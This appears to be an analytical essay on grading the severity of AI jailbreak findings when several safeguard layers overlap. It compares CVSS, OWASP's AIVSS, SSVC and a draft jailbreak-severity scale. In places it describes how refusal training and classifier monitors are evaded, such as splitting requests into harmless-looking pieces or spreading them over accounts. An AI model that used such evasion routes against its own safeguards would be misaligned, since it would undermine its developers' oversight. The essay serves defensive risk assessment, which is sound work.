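# Rating the severity of an AI safeguard gap when other safeguards partly cover it

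## Layered safeguards, gaps and what a severity rating measures

AI developers protect the models they release with several safeguards, or layers, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or using a separate program to screen its answers. All the safeguards around one deployed system make up its stack. Outside researchers and the developers' own testers regularly find ways past single layers, and the developer then has to grade the severity of each finding, usually between low and critical. Grading is difficult when other layers remain, because they may still stop part of the misuse. No standard method exists for grading these cases. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that the field has no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and published a draft of one.

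Suppose a security researcher discovers a wording that gets requests past a model's classifier, a separate AI model that screens traffic for dangerous content. The researcher tries it on ten types of request for an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in software to break into it. The classifier blocked all ten types before, but it lets four through with the new wording. The model itself refuses two of those four, because its refusal training still works on them, and answers the other two with working exploits. A day later, the developer detects the activity in an account review and suspends the researcher's account. A reasonable person could defend rating this finding either critical or low.

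### When each safeguard acts

Safeguards act before the model answers, while it is answering, or afterwards, and the timing limits what each one can prevent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, publicly describes one stack of safeguards in detail. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, a label that describes what the model can do rather than the severity of a finding. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write exploits for them without a person guiding each step, so the stack has to control the kind of request in the example.

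The first safeguard is access control, with OpenAI reserving the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for vetted users. Under standard access, the model Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is usable. Under Daybreak Blue, the access tier for verified defenders, it completed 92%. An attacker who steals a vetted user's account could therefore get much more help from the model than one who signs up as a stranger, and OpenAI includes stolen trusted accounts in its threat model.

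Several layers work while the model is producing its answer. Refusal training is part of the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers monitor the model. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers track the model's internal numerical states. If the pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check reviews the content, then either resumes or ends it. A two-tier monitor also scans all conversations. Its first tier is a fast classifier that only decides whether the topic is in a protected area (cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry). Flagged content goes to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk.

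Afterwards, OpenAI looks at accounts more than at single answers. An account that crosses a risk threshold can go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company may then add monitoring, restrict access to the sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It can also apply a stricter refusal boundary to a higher-risk account, so account review can tighten an earlier safeguard for future requests.

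Account review limits how much an attacker gets in total, but it does not stop the first answer and cannot take back an exploit that the user has already copied. For biology, OpenAI is "less concerned about a single model response bypassing one defensive layer" because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That reasoning applies less easily to exploits, where one working program may be all that the attacker wanted. OpenAI seems to recognize this difference, because for cybersecurity it prioritizes attacks that work broadly but keeps in scope narrow failures that enable a consequential step toward severe harm.

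Other stacks are much the same. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic combines classifiers with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which examines traffic after the fact. Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards already included most of these layers, along with a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. Developers stack safeguards because every layer has known weaknesses. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes them. Rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps can defeat refusal training. Language models prompted to act as classifiers can miss a malicious task when the attacker divides it into harmless-looking pieces or spreads it over several accounts. Human reviewers judge ambiguous cases better, but they are slow and always in short supply.

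### Gaps, bypasses and overlap

A safeguard gap is a class of inputs or actions that a safeguard was built to stop but does not. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a technique that gets a harmful request past one or more safeguards. In the example, the special wording is the bypass, and the four types of request that now pass the classifier are the gap.

The definition depends on what the developer intended, so some findings that look like failures don't count. Anthropic publishes its models' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, so a trick that makes Claude reveal them isn't evidence of a gap. Fable 5's classifiers also deliberately block many fairly harmless security requests as a "safety margin" to make it less likely that a dangerous one gets through. A technique that gets an answer to one of these requests has bypassed the classifiers but released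 little that Anthropic was worried about. By contrast, Anthropic expects to block exploit development until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.

A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, measured on a particular set of inputs. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests is a miss rate of 8.5%, and the older model's was 41%. Neither number measures how often a harmful request succeeds in practice. According to OpenAI's system card, attacker models wrote many of the prompts specifically to beat earlier models, so the scores do not represent ordinary traffic. The tests also ran on the model without its production safeguards, so they measure one layer only.

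How much a second layer helps depends on which requests it misses. The table below uses the same ten types of exploit request. In every row, the classifier and refusal training each miss four types, a miss rate of 40%.

| Case | Classifier misses types | Refusal training misses types | Types that pass both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full redundancy | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | none |
| Partial overlap | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 9, 10 | 3, 4 |
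| No overlap | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Overlap here means how much of one safeguard's gap another safeguard covers. With full redundancy, refusal training stops everything in the classifier's gap, and with no overlap it stops nothing there, though it may still be useful elsewhere. The middle row shows the case in the researcher's report. Two layers with identical miss rates can therefore let through anywhere from none to four of the ten types. The rows differ in the conditional miss rate, which is the share of inputs already past one safeguard that another also lets through.

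Counting types is crude because it ignores how dangerous each type is. If types 3 and 4 are exploits for a widely used browser and types 1 and 2 are classroom exercises, refusal training has covered half of the gap but removed very little of the danger. The table also lists each type as either stopped or not, although a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on another.

Finding out which row applies takes some work. A test of the full stack would show two types getting through, but it would take a test of the classifier alone to show that the classifier had failed on four. That second test wouldn't cover the refusals behind the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum describes using tests of individual safeguards to locate the weak component, and tests of safeguards in combination to get a better picture of how the system will behave in use. An outside researcher may be unable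 to test safeguards individually. OpenAI gave its contracted testers feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack, which goes beyond ordinary product access. Without that feedback, a researcher may see that a request was blocked but not know which layer blocked it, so the developer has to work out how much of the gap the other layers cover.

### Severity, likelihood, residual risk and priority

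People use "severity" to mean several different things, including likelihood, residual risk and priority. Here it means how bad a finding is on the scale of the rating method in use. Likelihood is the chance that someone uses the gap and causes harm within a given period. Residual risk is the risk that remains after every safeguard has acted, and it combines the size of the possible harm with its probability. Priority is how soon the developer should fix the finding, which depends on its severity, the cost of the repair, how exposed the system is, and what other work is waiting.

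OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) shows how easily the senses of "severity" can be confused. For cyber offense and some other risks, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm. It then considers the residual risk given the safeguards in place, and does not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further measures reduce it. Severity here describes the harm itself, and the harms are very large, including incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A reader who applies this sense to a bypass report will ask what the worst exploit could do, while someone who grades software flaws for a living will probably ask how badly the classifier failed.

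Severity, likelihood of harm and priority can differ in ordinary cases. A bypass that took specialists months to find, and that only they know, can be severe but unlikely to cause harm for now. A minor gap can have high priority because an engineer can close it in an hour, while a worse one has to be left until the next training run.

Two people can agree on what happened and still disagree about the rating. Suppose the engineer who maintains the classifier calls the researcher's finding critical, and the manager responsible for the deployed product calls it low. The engineer is rating the classifier, which fails to stop four of the ten types of request it was meant to stop. The manager is rating the increase in residual risk, which comes from two of those types and depends on how much an attacker can extract before account review takes effect. If refusal training stopped working, the manager's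 rating would go up but the engineer's would stay the same.

If both ratings would move by about the same amount, the disagreement is more likely to be factual. The engineer may expect the two refusals to fail as soon as an attacker rewords the request, or may think that a day before suspension gives the attacker plenty of time. Further testing can help with those questions, but it can't settle which quantity the word "critical" should refer to.

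### What depends on the rating

That choice matters because other people act on the rating without rereading the report behind it. Security teams commonly set repair deadlines by severity. Bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, usually pay more for worse ones, and Anthropic has opened one on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. OpenAI determines the severity of a safety incident during triage, then analyzes whether the law requires a report to the authorities. Anthropic wants a shared scale partly so that developers and governments can discuss the risk from a given jailbreak in consistent terms. The most drastic response is to withdraw a model, as happened with Fable 5 for part of June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had concluded the industry has no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks or respond to them.

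These decisions require different information. To schedule a repair, an engineer needs to know which layer failed and how badly. A bounty pays for a discovery, which is just as significant if a layer the researcher couldn't see caught half of the requests. Whether to alert a government or withdraw a model depends much more on the harm that can still get through. A single rating used for all of these decisions will suit some of them poorly.

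There are four competing views on what the rating should measure. The first is that it should measure only the flaw in the failed safeguard, with no reduction for the safeguards that remain. The second is that it should measure uplift, which is what the bypass lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow. The third is that a bypass is serious only if it gets past every safeguard and delivers the harmful capability. The fourth is that the rating should measure how much the gap raises total risk, after accounting for every remaining safeguard.

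## First position: rate the flaw by itself, as CVSS does

The engineer who called the researcher's finding critical was rating the classifier alone, even though refusal training still blocks half of what gets past it. One good reason to rate this way is that the rating doesn't go out of date when other safeguards are weakened or removed. A developer may relax refusals in the next model because customers complained about them, or switch off a monitor that costs too much to run. Nobody is likely to go back through old bypass reports then and raise every rating that depended on those safeguards.

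Intrinsic ratings also let organizations compare findings. Suppose two companies license the same classifier. One puts it in front of a model with strong refusal training, and the other in front of a model with hardly any. If each company rates the new wording by what gets through its own stack, the first may report a low severity and the second a critical one. The classifier's maker will learn very little from either rating about how badly its product failed.

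About twenty years ago, software security settled on rating each flaw by itself. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw in software, hardware or firmware a score from 0 to 10, with bands for Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 and above). The current rules are in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) from FIRST, a US nonprofit that helps computer security incident response teams.

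### Base, threat and environmental metrics

An analyst scores a flaw by answering a list of multiple-choice questions called metrics. The Base metrics cover properties that stay the same over time and from one customer to another: how an attacker reaches the flaw, what obstacles the attacker faces, and how much damage a successful attack does. The only Threat metric, Exploit Maturity, records whether anyone has published or used an attack. Environmental metrics adjust the score for one organization's systems, including the defenses it has added. Supplemental metrics give context but don't change the score.

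The maker of a product normally fills in the Base metrics, and its customers fill in the Threat and Environmental ones. If a customer leaves those blank, the score is calculated as if attackers were already exploiting the flaw and losing the affected system would be catastrophic. Analysts must also assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly. A Base score published alone is therefore close to a worst case. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the Base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk.

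The method is most convincing for software libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. An analyst can't know how all those programs will use a library, so FIRST recommends assuming a reasonable worst case, for example that a program feeds an image converter unchecked pictures from the internet. Whoever ships a product containing the library then scores the flaw again for that product. If the product never calls the faulty code, the score is 0. A Base score is labeled CVSS-B, and one that also includes Environmental metrics is labeled CVSS-BE, so readers can tell what went into each number. The engineer and the manager could likewise publish two labeled ratings of the researcher's finding instead of arguing over one.

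### From a formula to a ranked table

Before version 4.0, the score came from a formula. In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, each answer has a number attached. For a flaw whose effects stay within the security boundary of the vulnerable component, the Base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

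Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. AV is the attack vector (how remote the attacker can be), AC is attack complexity, PR is the privileges the attacker needs, and UI is whether someone other than the attacker has to do something.

Suppose anyone can attack a flaw over the internet, without an account or another person's help, and the attack causes a high loss on all three impacts. Each impact counts as 0.56, so Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. With low Attack Complexity, Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, a Critical score. If Attack Complexity is high instead, 0.44 replaces 0.77 and Exploitability falls to 2.22. The sum is then 8.09, which rounds up to 8.1, a High score.

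A built-in defense that an attacker has to get around therefore lowers the score by about 1.7 points. It lowers the score of a much less harmful flaw by about the same amount, because the formula adds its two parts together. If the only damage is a low loss of confidentiality, for example, the score drops from 5.3 to 3.7. This is odd, because a defense that stops half of all attacks prevents far more harm on a serious flaw than on a minor one.

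FIRST dropped this formula in version 4.0. The new metrics allow about 15 million combinations of answers, too many for anyone to rank, so FIRST's working group sorted them into 270 sets of similar severity. Experts compared the sets with each other, and the group turned their judgments into a ranking with Elo, which ranks chess players by their results. Five members marked where they thought each severity band should begin, and the group averaged their choices. A lookup table now gives each set a score, with small adjustments for individual answers within the set.

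### Where other defenses enter the score

Base scores account for some defenses. Attack Complexity covers built-in protections whose main purpose is security, such as address space randomization, which shuffles a program's memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. Attack Complexity is high if the attacker has to get around such a protection, and low otherwise. Version 4.0 has a separate metric, Attack Requirements, for obstacles that nobody intended as a defense, such as having to win a race between two operations. Version 3.1 rated both kinds of obstacle as high complexity. FIRST split them because beating randomization takes much more engineering than repeating an attack until the timing works.

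Defenses that a particular customer has added, such as custom firewall filters, belong in the Environmental metrics. The analyst accounts for them by replacing a Base answer with a modified one in the calculation. In one of FIRST's examples, a database flaw scores 5.1 because attackers can reach it over a network. A customer who is confident that the database is on a secure network cut off from the internet can change that answer, which lowers the score to 4.9. Modified answers can also raise a score, for instance when an organization grants administrator rights that the product normally restricts.

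All of these credits are coarse. Attack Complexity has only two values, so a protection that stops almost every attack and one that stops about half of them get the same value. In version 4.0, a second obstacle also lowers the score very little, because Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements together form a group with only two levels. An obstacle under either metric moves the flaw to the milder level, and obstacles under both leave it there with a small adjustment.

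FIRST designed CVSS to rate flaws one at a time, but it also gives guidance for attacks that combine several. The analyst scores each flaw separately and may add a score for the whole chain, using the easiest access and the worst damage among the flaws. In FIRST's example, one flaw lets only someone with a local account do serious damage. Another lets a remote stranger run code on the machine, with minor effects, if a user is tricked into helping. Together they let the stranger do the serious damage, and the chain's score is not lowered for requiring two attacks. A developer could use the same rule when one researcher reports a classifier bypass and another reports a refusal bypass, each of which looked minor while the other layer held. Analysts may also name the kinds of flaw that attackers often combine with the one they are scoring, which would be sensible for any classifier bypass.

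CVSS might not support the engineer's decision to rate the classifier alone. FIRST treats a component that serves only one product as part of that product, such as a database used only by a smart speaker. A classifier that screens one model's traffic seems to be in the same position. If so, the system being assessed would include the model, and refusal training would be one of its built-in protections.

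Even so, refusal training would not lower the rating in the researcher's case. Of the four types of request that pass the classifier, it stops types 1 and 2, but types 3 and 4 get through without further effort, so their Attack Complexity is low. When a flaw scores differently on different versions of a product, FIRST says that a publisher who gives only one score must give the highest. If the same rule applies to types of request, types 3 and 4 determine the rating. Only full redundancy, where refusal training stops all four types, would make Attack Complexity high. In the worked example, that change lowered the score from Critical to High.

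### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The impact metrics are the harder problem. CVSS covers three kinds of damage: someone reads information they shouldn't, someone alters data, or a service stops working. Version 4.0 has two ratings for each kind, one for the vulnerable system and one for other systems the attack affects.

When a jailbreak produces a working exploit, the developer's private data stays private, nobody has altered anything, and the service keeps running. An analyst who answers "none" to all three impact questions gets a score of 0 under version 3.1, however easy the attack is. Another analyst could answer "high" for integrity, because FIRST's definition of a high integrity loss includes "a complete loss of protection", which arguably describes a safeguard that has stopped working. With the other answers as in the worked example, the score is then 7.5. A third might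 count the computers that the exploit will later break into, answer "high" to all three questions, and get 9.8.

FIRST's guidance seems to rule out the 9.8, because analysts should stop at an outcome they are confident the attacker can achieve. In the user guide's example, a flaw that reveals an administrator's password to a remote attacker counts only as a loss of confidentiality, since the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker has anywhere to use it. An exploit that a model has just written is a similar case. That leaves 0 and 7.5, and the choice between them depends little on what the exploit can do.

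CVSS 4.0 counts injuries to people only in its Environmental and Supplemental metrics, and only when exploiting the flaw will predictably hurt someone, as with a medical device. A model that explains something dangerous to a stranger doesn't fit that description well. CVSS works better for AI agents that can act on other systems. If hidden instructions in a web page cause an agent to delete a customer's files, that is a loss of integrity and probably of availability in the ordinary sense.

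### Attempts to score attacks on AI

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) was an early test of CVSS on language models. The researchers used CVSS and three other methods to score 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned training data. Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) chose the values, and the researchers averaged these and reviewed the reasoning behind them. The scores varied little from attack to attack. The researchers concluded that many of the metrics, especially those with fixed sets of answers like the ones in CVSS, don't suit attacks on language models.

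The result is plausible, since metrics that don't apply to an attack will tend to get the same answer every time. But averaging three sets of scores and rounding them also makes the results more alike, so the method may have caused some of the similarity. Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked the AI scores against existing ones for nine known software flaws. The CVSS answers matched completely for seven flaws, but the answers for SSVC, a method based on decision trees, matched completely for only one. The researchers attributed the few differences they saw mainly to changes since the original assessments. The study is best read as an early sign of a problem, from a time when no scoring system had been made for AI.

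There are now at least two. Anthropic's draft framework, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, rates what a bypass gives an attacker. OWASP, a nonprofit community that works on software security, kept CVSS and built on top of it. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is for AI agents, and version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The calculation has two steps:

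Agentic uplift = (10 − CVSS Base score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS Base score + agentic uplift) × mitigation factor

The first step raises the CVSS score by part of the gap between it and 10. The assessor scores ten traits at 0, 0.5 or 1 each, such as whether the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, and whether it remembers things between sessions. The assessor then multiplies the gap by one-tenth of the traits' total and by a threat multiplier, which is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the traits add up to 6.5, so the increase is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98, and the result is 7.1,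 which is High.

Other safeguards enter through the mitigation factor, which has three permitted values:

| Mitigation | What the assessor needs to find | Factor | Highest possible score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None or weak (the default) | Mitigations are absent or ineffective | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| Partial | Some exist, but they are incomplete, unreliable or untested under realistic attack | 0.83 | 8.3 |
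| Strong | They are effective, validated and consistently enforceable in real use | 0.67 | 6.7 |

The last column follows from the multiplication. A finding with partial mitigation can never be Critical, and one with strong mitigation can never be rated above Medium, no matter what the attacker can do with the requests that still get through. OWASP chose 0.67 as the floor because it believes no mitigation can remove all of the risk that agents add. It describes the number as a provisional value agreed on by its designers, and plans to adjust it as organizations report how well their mitigations work.

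OWASP does require assessors to use a factor of 1.00 unless they can show effective, validated mitigations that materially reduce exploitability or impact. But its definitions don't require a mitigation to fail independently of the safeguard that broke. Suppose the classifier and refusal training both miss only types 1 to 4 of the ten types. Refusal training would do reasonably well in a general test because it stops the other six, and an assessor who relied on that test might apply 0.83, even though refusal training stops nothing that gets past the classifier. A careful assessor would notice this, because "materially reduce" can only sensibly refer to the flaw being rated, but the method doesn't require a test on the requests in the gap.

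An assessor can also count a defense twice. In the online assistant example, OWASP set Attack Complexity to high partly because the attacker has to avoid triggering safety filters, so those filters have already lowered the CVSS score. The example then uses a mitigation factor of 1.00, which avoids counting them again. But under the same formula, another assessor could treat the filters as partial mitigation and report 5.9 instead of 7.1.

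AIVSS also inherits CVSS's problem with impact. The example records the assistant's inaccurate answers as low losses of confidentiality and integrity, which fits poorly. The ten traits don't solve this because they describe how the agent works, not what an attacker got from it, so they can't distinguish a bypass that yields a phishing email from one that yields a browser exploit.

### Can anyone do arithmetic with "low" and "high"?

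Another objection to both systems is that they do arithmetic on ordinal categories such as "low" and "high", which have an order but no measured distance between them. An attack of high complexity is harder than one of low complexity, but there is no empirical basis for counting the first as 0.44 and the second as 0.77. The results of multiplying and adding such numbers can therefore depend on arbitrary choices of value.

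Under the version 3.1 formula, the flaw that scored 8.1 has high Attack Complexity and needs no account. An otherwise identical flaw with low complexity that requires an ordinary user account scores 8.8. If FIRST had chosen 0.60 for high complexity instead of 0.44, high would still be the harder category, but the first flaw would score 9.0 and overtake the second. Whether a technical defense lowers the score more than a login requirement therefore depends on the choice of constant. OWASP accepts that its own scores are ordinal and tells users not to average them or treat differences within a band as meaningful, but it still multiplies them by 0.83. Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis face the same objection when they multiply rankings together.

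FIRST's explanation of where the constants came from is a partial answer. Its working group assigned metric values and severity bands to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those bands. On this account, the formula is a convenient approximation of expert judgment and doesn't measure anything directly. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination that experts consider High can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

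Version 4.0 handles this better because experts ordered its 270 sets by comparing them directly. The difference in Elo points between two sets also predicts how often an expert would call one more severe than the other. Within each set, though, the calculation still counts the steps between answers as if they were equal in size. And because the experts were ranking software flaws, their judgments are reasonable evidence that one combination of answers is worse than another for a web server, but they don't show how far refusal training should lower the rating of a jailbreak.

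The other option is to do without numbers, as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) does. Developed at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), SSVC uses decision trees. An analyst answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether it gives an attacker partial or total control, and whether public safety is at stake. People decide in advance which action each combination of answers leads to, such as deferring the repair or starting it immediately, so they don't have to quantify the differences between answers. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* puts CVSS itself in this form, with a table that turns the metric groups into a severity band without producing a score. OWASP is working on SSVC trees for AI agents, to be used alongside AIVSS.

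A decision tree could handle partial coverage more openly than a mitigation factor does. One question might be whether the remaining safeguards stop the requests in the gap, with "all", "some", "none" and "not tested" as possible answers. An assessor who hadn't run the test would have to answer "not tested", and the developer could assign those findings to a stricter branch. But SSVC gives up much of what made intrinsic ratings attractive. Its trees are meant to differ between organizations, so two companies with the same faulty classifier could again reach different results. The outcome is also a priority for when a company should act, so it doesn't give the classifier's maker or anyone else a measure of how badly the classifier failed.

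## Second position: rate what the bypass gives an attacker

People who take this position rate uplift, which is how much help a bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools. This separates a jailbreak that yields a phishing email from one that yields a browser exploit, which is hard to do with CVSS or AIVSS. If the researcher's new wording only gets a model to write exploits that anyone can download, the uplift and the rating are both zero, even though the classifier has failed badly.

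The most detailed proposal of this kind is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic outlined on June 30, 2026 and published as an early draft within days. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic first gave trusted defenders its Mythos Preview model. The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so a bypass that yields advice on pathogens would need a separate scale.

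### Four axes and a sum

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon that could become a real problem. The table combines Anthropic's draft with a shorter version reproduced in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

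| Axis | Low end | High end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
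| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The assessor scores capability gain from 0 to 4 by comparing the jailbroken model with what attackers can already get, which may include vulnerability scanners, public exploit frameworks and other deployed AI models. Anthropic lowers the score for unreliable output because the attacker then needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. For example, if the model produces ten supposed exploits and only two work, the attacker has to work out which two.

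Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who is already good at hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be with language models. A jailbreak that takes a week of delicate prompting but produces an exploit few experts could write is high on capability gain and low on ease. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), discoverability also has a middle level for techniques that an ordinary red-team effort would find.

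The assessor adds the four scores, and the total falls into one of five bands: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below it. If "several" meant four, one CJS-4 finding would be as serious as 64 CJS-1 findings (4 × 4 × 4).

Adding points is easier to defend on a scale like this than in CVSS 3.1, where a defense oddly took about 1.7 points off serious and minor flaws alike. A defense that stops half of all attacks roughly halves the harm from a flaw, and on a logarithmic scale, halving the harm always subtracts the same number of points. But Anthropic describes its scale as only "logarithmic in spirit", and it offers no evidence that one point of discoverability multiplies harm by as much as one point of capability gain.

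If capability gain is 0, the assessor stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0. Without this rule, a useless jailbreak would still get points for being public and easy to use. In Anthropic's examples, which Mitchell cites, a jailbreak that yields a SQL injection (an attack that slips commands into a database query) from common tutorials is CJS-0, the bottom of the scale. A public prompt that turns off safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, the top.

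No other capability score has this effect. A jailbreak with a gain of 1 and high scores elsewhere can reach the same total as one with a gain of 4 that is narrow, laborious and secret. That may well be right, since thousands of people could use the public jailbreak this week, while the researcher who found the secret one may never share it. But it means a CJS level measures more than uplift, because discoverability is mostly about likelihood.

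Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives some possible reasons for raising it. A single output may be serious enough to require a response by itself, such as a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The developer may be unable to fix the jailbreak soon. Or the jailbreak may become materially worse when combined with other open findings.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

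Anthropic's main worked example is Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that let attackers run code on a server by getting it to log a particular piece of text. Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks a model and it finds this flaw. Two versions of the example are set in December 2021, when the flaw became public. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then, so the capability gain is large. The model does essentially the same thing in the present-day version, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

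The floor rule doesn't prevent this drop, because it limits an assessor's discretion only within one assessment. Someone who reassesses the jailbreak later, when attackers have better public tools, can give it a lower score.

A model that finds Log4Shell today might be recalling a description from its training data, or it might be working through the code. A model that can find the flaw from the code alone could probably also find flaws nobody knows about yet. A jailbreak that unlocks this ability is very useful to an attacker, even if the demonstration itself gives them nothing. Researchers who report jailbreaks responsibly have good reason to demonstrate them on old, patched flaws, where the capability gain is almost by definition zero. An assessor who scores only the demonstration will give capability gain a 0, stop, and never assess breadth, which would have covered the technique's other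 uses. Anthropic defines capability gain by how far the technique takes an attacker, so a careful assessor should try the technique on harder tasks before entering a 0.

The tools available to attackers can change within months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Five months later, they found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was also strong at this. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so Zhipu can't take it back. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that produced complete exploits would therefore have given attackers more in July than in October.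 How much more depends on how Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 compare on the same tasks.

### A broken rule is not always a harm

People who favor rating uplift argue that developers block requests to prevent harm, so a bypass matters only as much as the harm it can lead to. A count of successful bypasses can be a poor measure of that harm. In test results that SC Media reported, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get offensive cyber tasks out of Fable 5, and could back up whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic described most of the tasks as simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, and had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on complex, realistic tasks. Help with the simple tasks might benefit someone with no skill, but a competent attacker would gain very little from it.

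The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 is a more contested case. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how researchers at Amazon and elsewhere apparently got the model to give them information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic's own tests, summarized by Resilient Cyber, then found that several less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations, so the uplift from those outputs was close to zero. The tests are good evidence that the outputs weren't new, but they have the same weakness as the present-day Log4Shell example, because they don't show what else the technique could have drawn out of a stronger model.

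Rating uplift also fits how Anthropic decides what to block. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. If other models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is good for Fable 5 to find and fix it too, because defenders usually gain more from knowing about it than attackers do. Rating every vulnerability the model reveals as a serious failure would give developers a reason to block much more of this work.

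A severity score that leaves out the baseline of what attackers could already do can be high for a bypass that gives them nothing new. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from a bug-bounty program for AI, scores a technique on how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it can be used for, and how good the output is, but has no term for the baseline. A prompt that gets ten models to recite well-known tutorials on many subjects could score highly on all of these measures, even though a search engine would have worked just as well.

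### Where the other safeguards come in

No CJS axis measures other safeguards, so an assessor has nowhere to record the layers around Fable 5's classifiers. The floor rule also prevents assessors from lowering a High finding to Medium on the grounds that monitoring will probably catch the attacker. CJS is much stricter here than AIVSS, where strong mitigation reduces the score by a third.

Other safeguards can still affect the score through capability gain. The assessor judges how much a successful jailbreak helps the attacker, and a request that the model refuses doesn't help. In the researcher's case, the model refuses types 1 and 2, so only types 3 and 4 count. Suppose types 1 and 2 are exploits for a widely used browser, and types 3 and 4 are classroom exercises. Refusal training then blocks everything of value to the attacker, so the capability gain is 0 and the finding is CJS-0. If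 the types are the other way around, refusal training barely lowers the score. This is better than the mitigation factor in AIVSS because the reduction depends on what refusal training stops inside this particular gap.

Fable 5 has another safeguard that works this way. When its classifiers detect a cyber request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A jailbreak that gets past Fable 5's safety training but still sets off the classifiers would get the attacker an answer from Opus 4.8, which the attacker could have used anyway, so the capability gain should be at or near 0.

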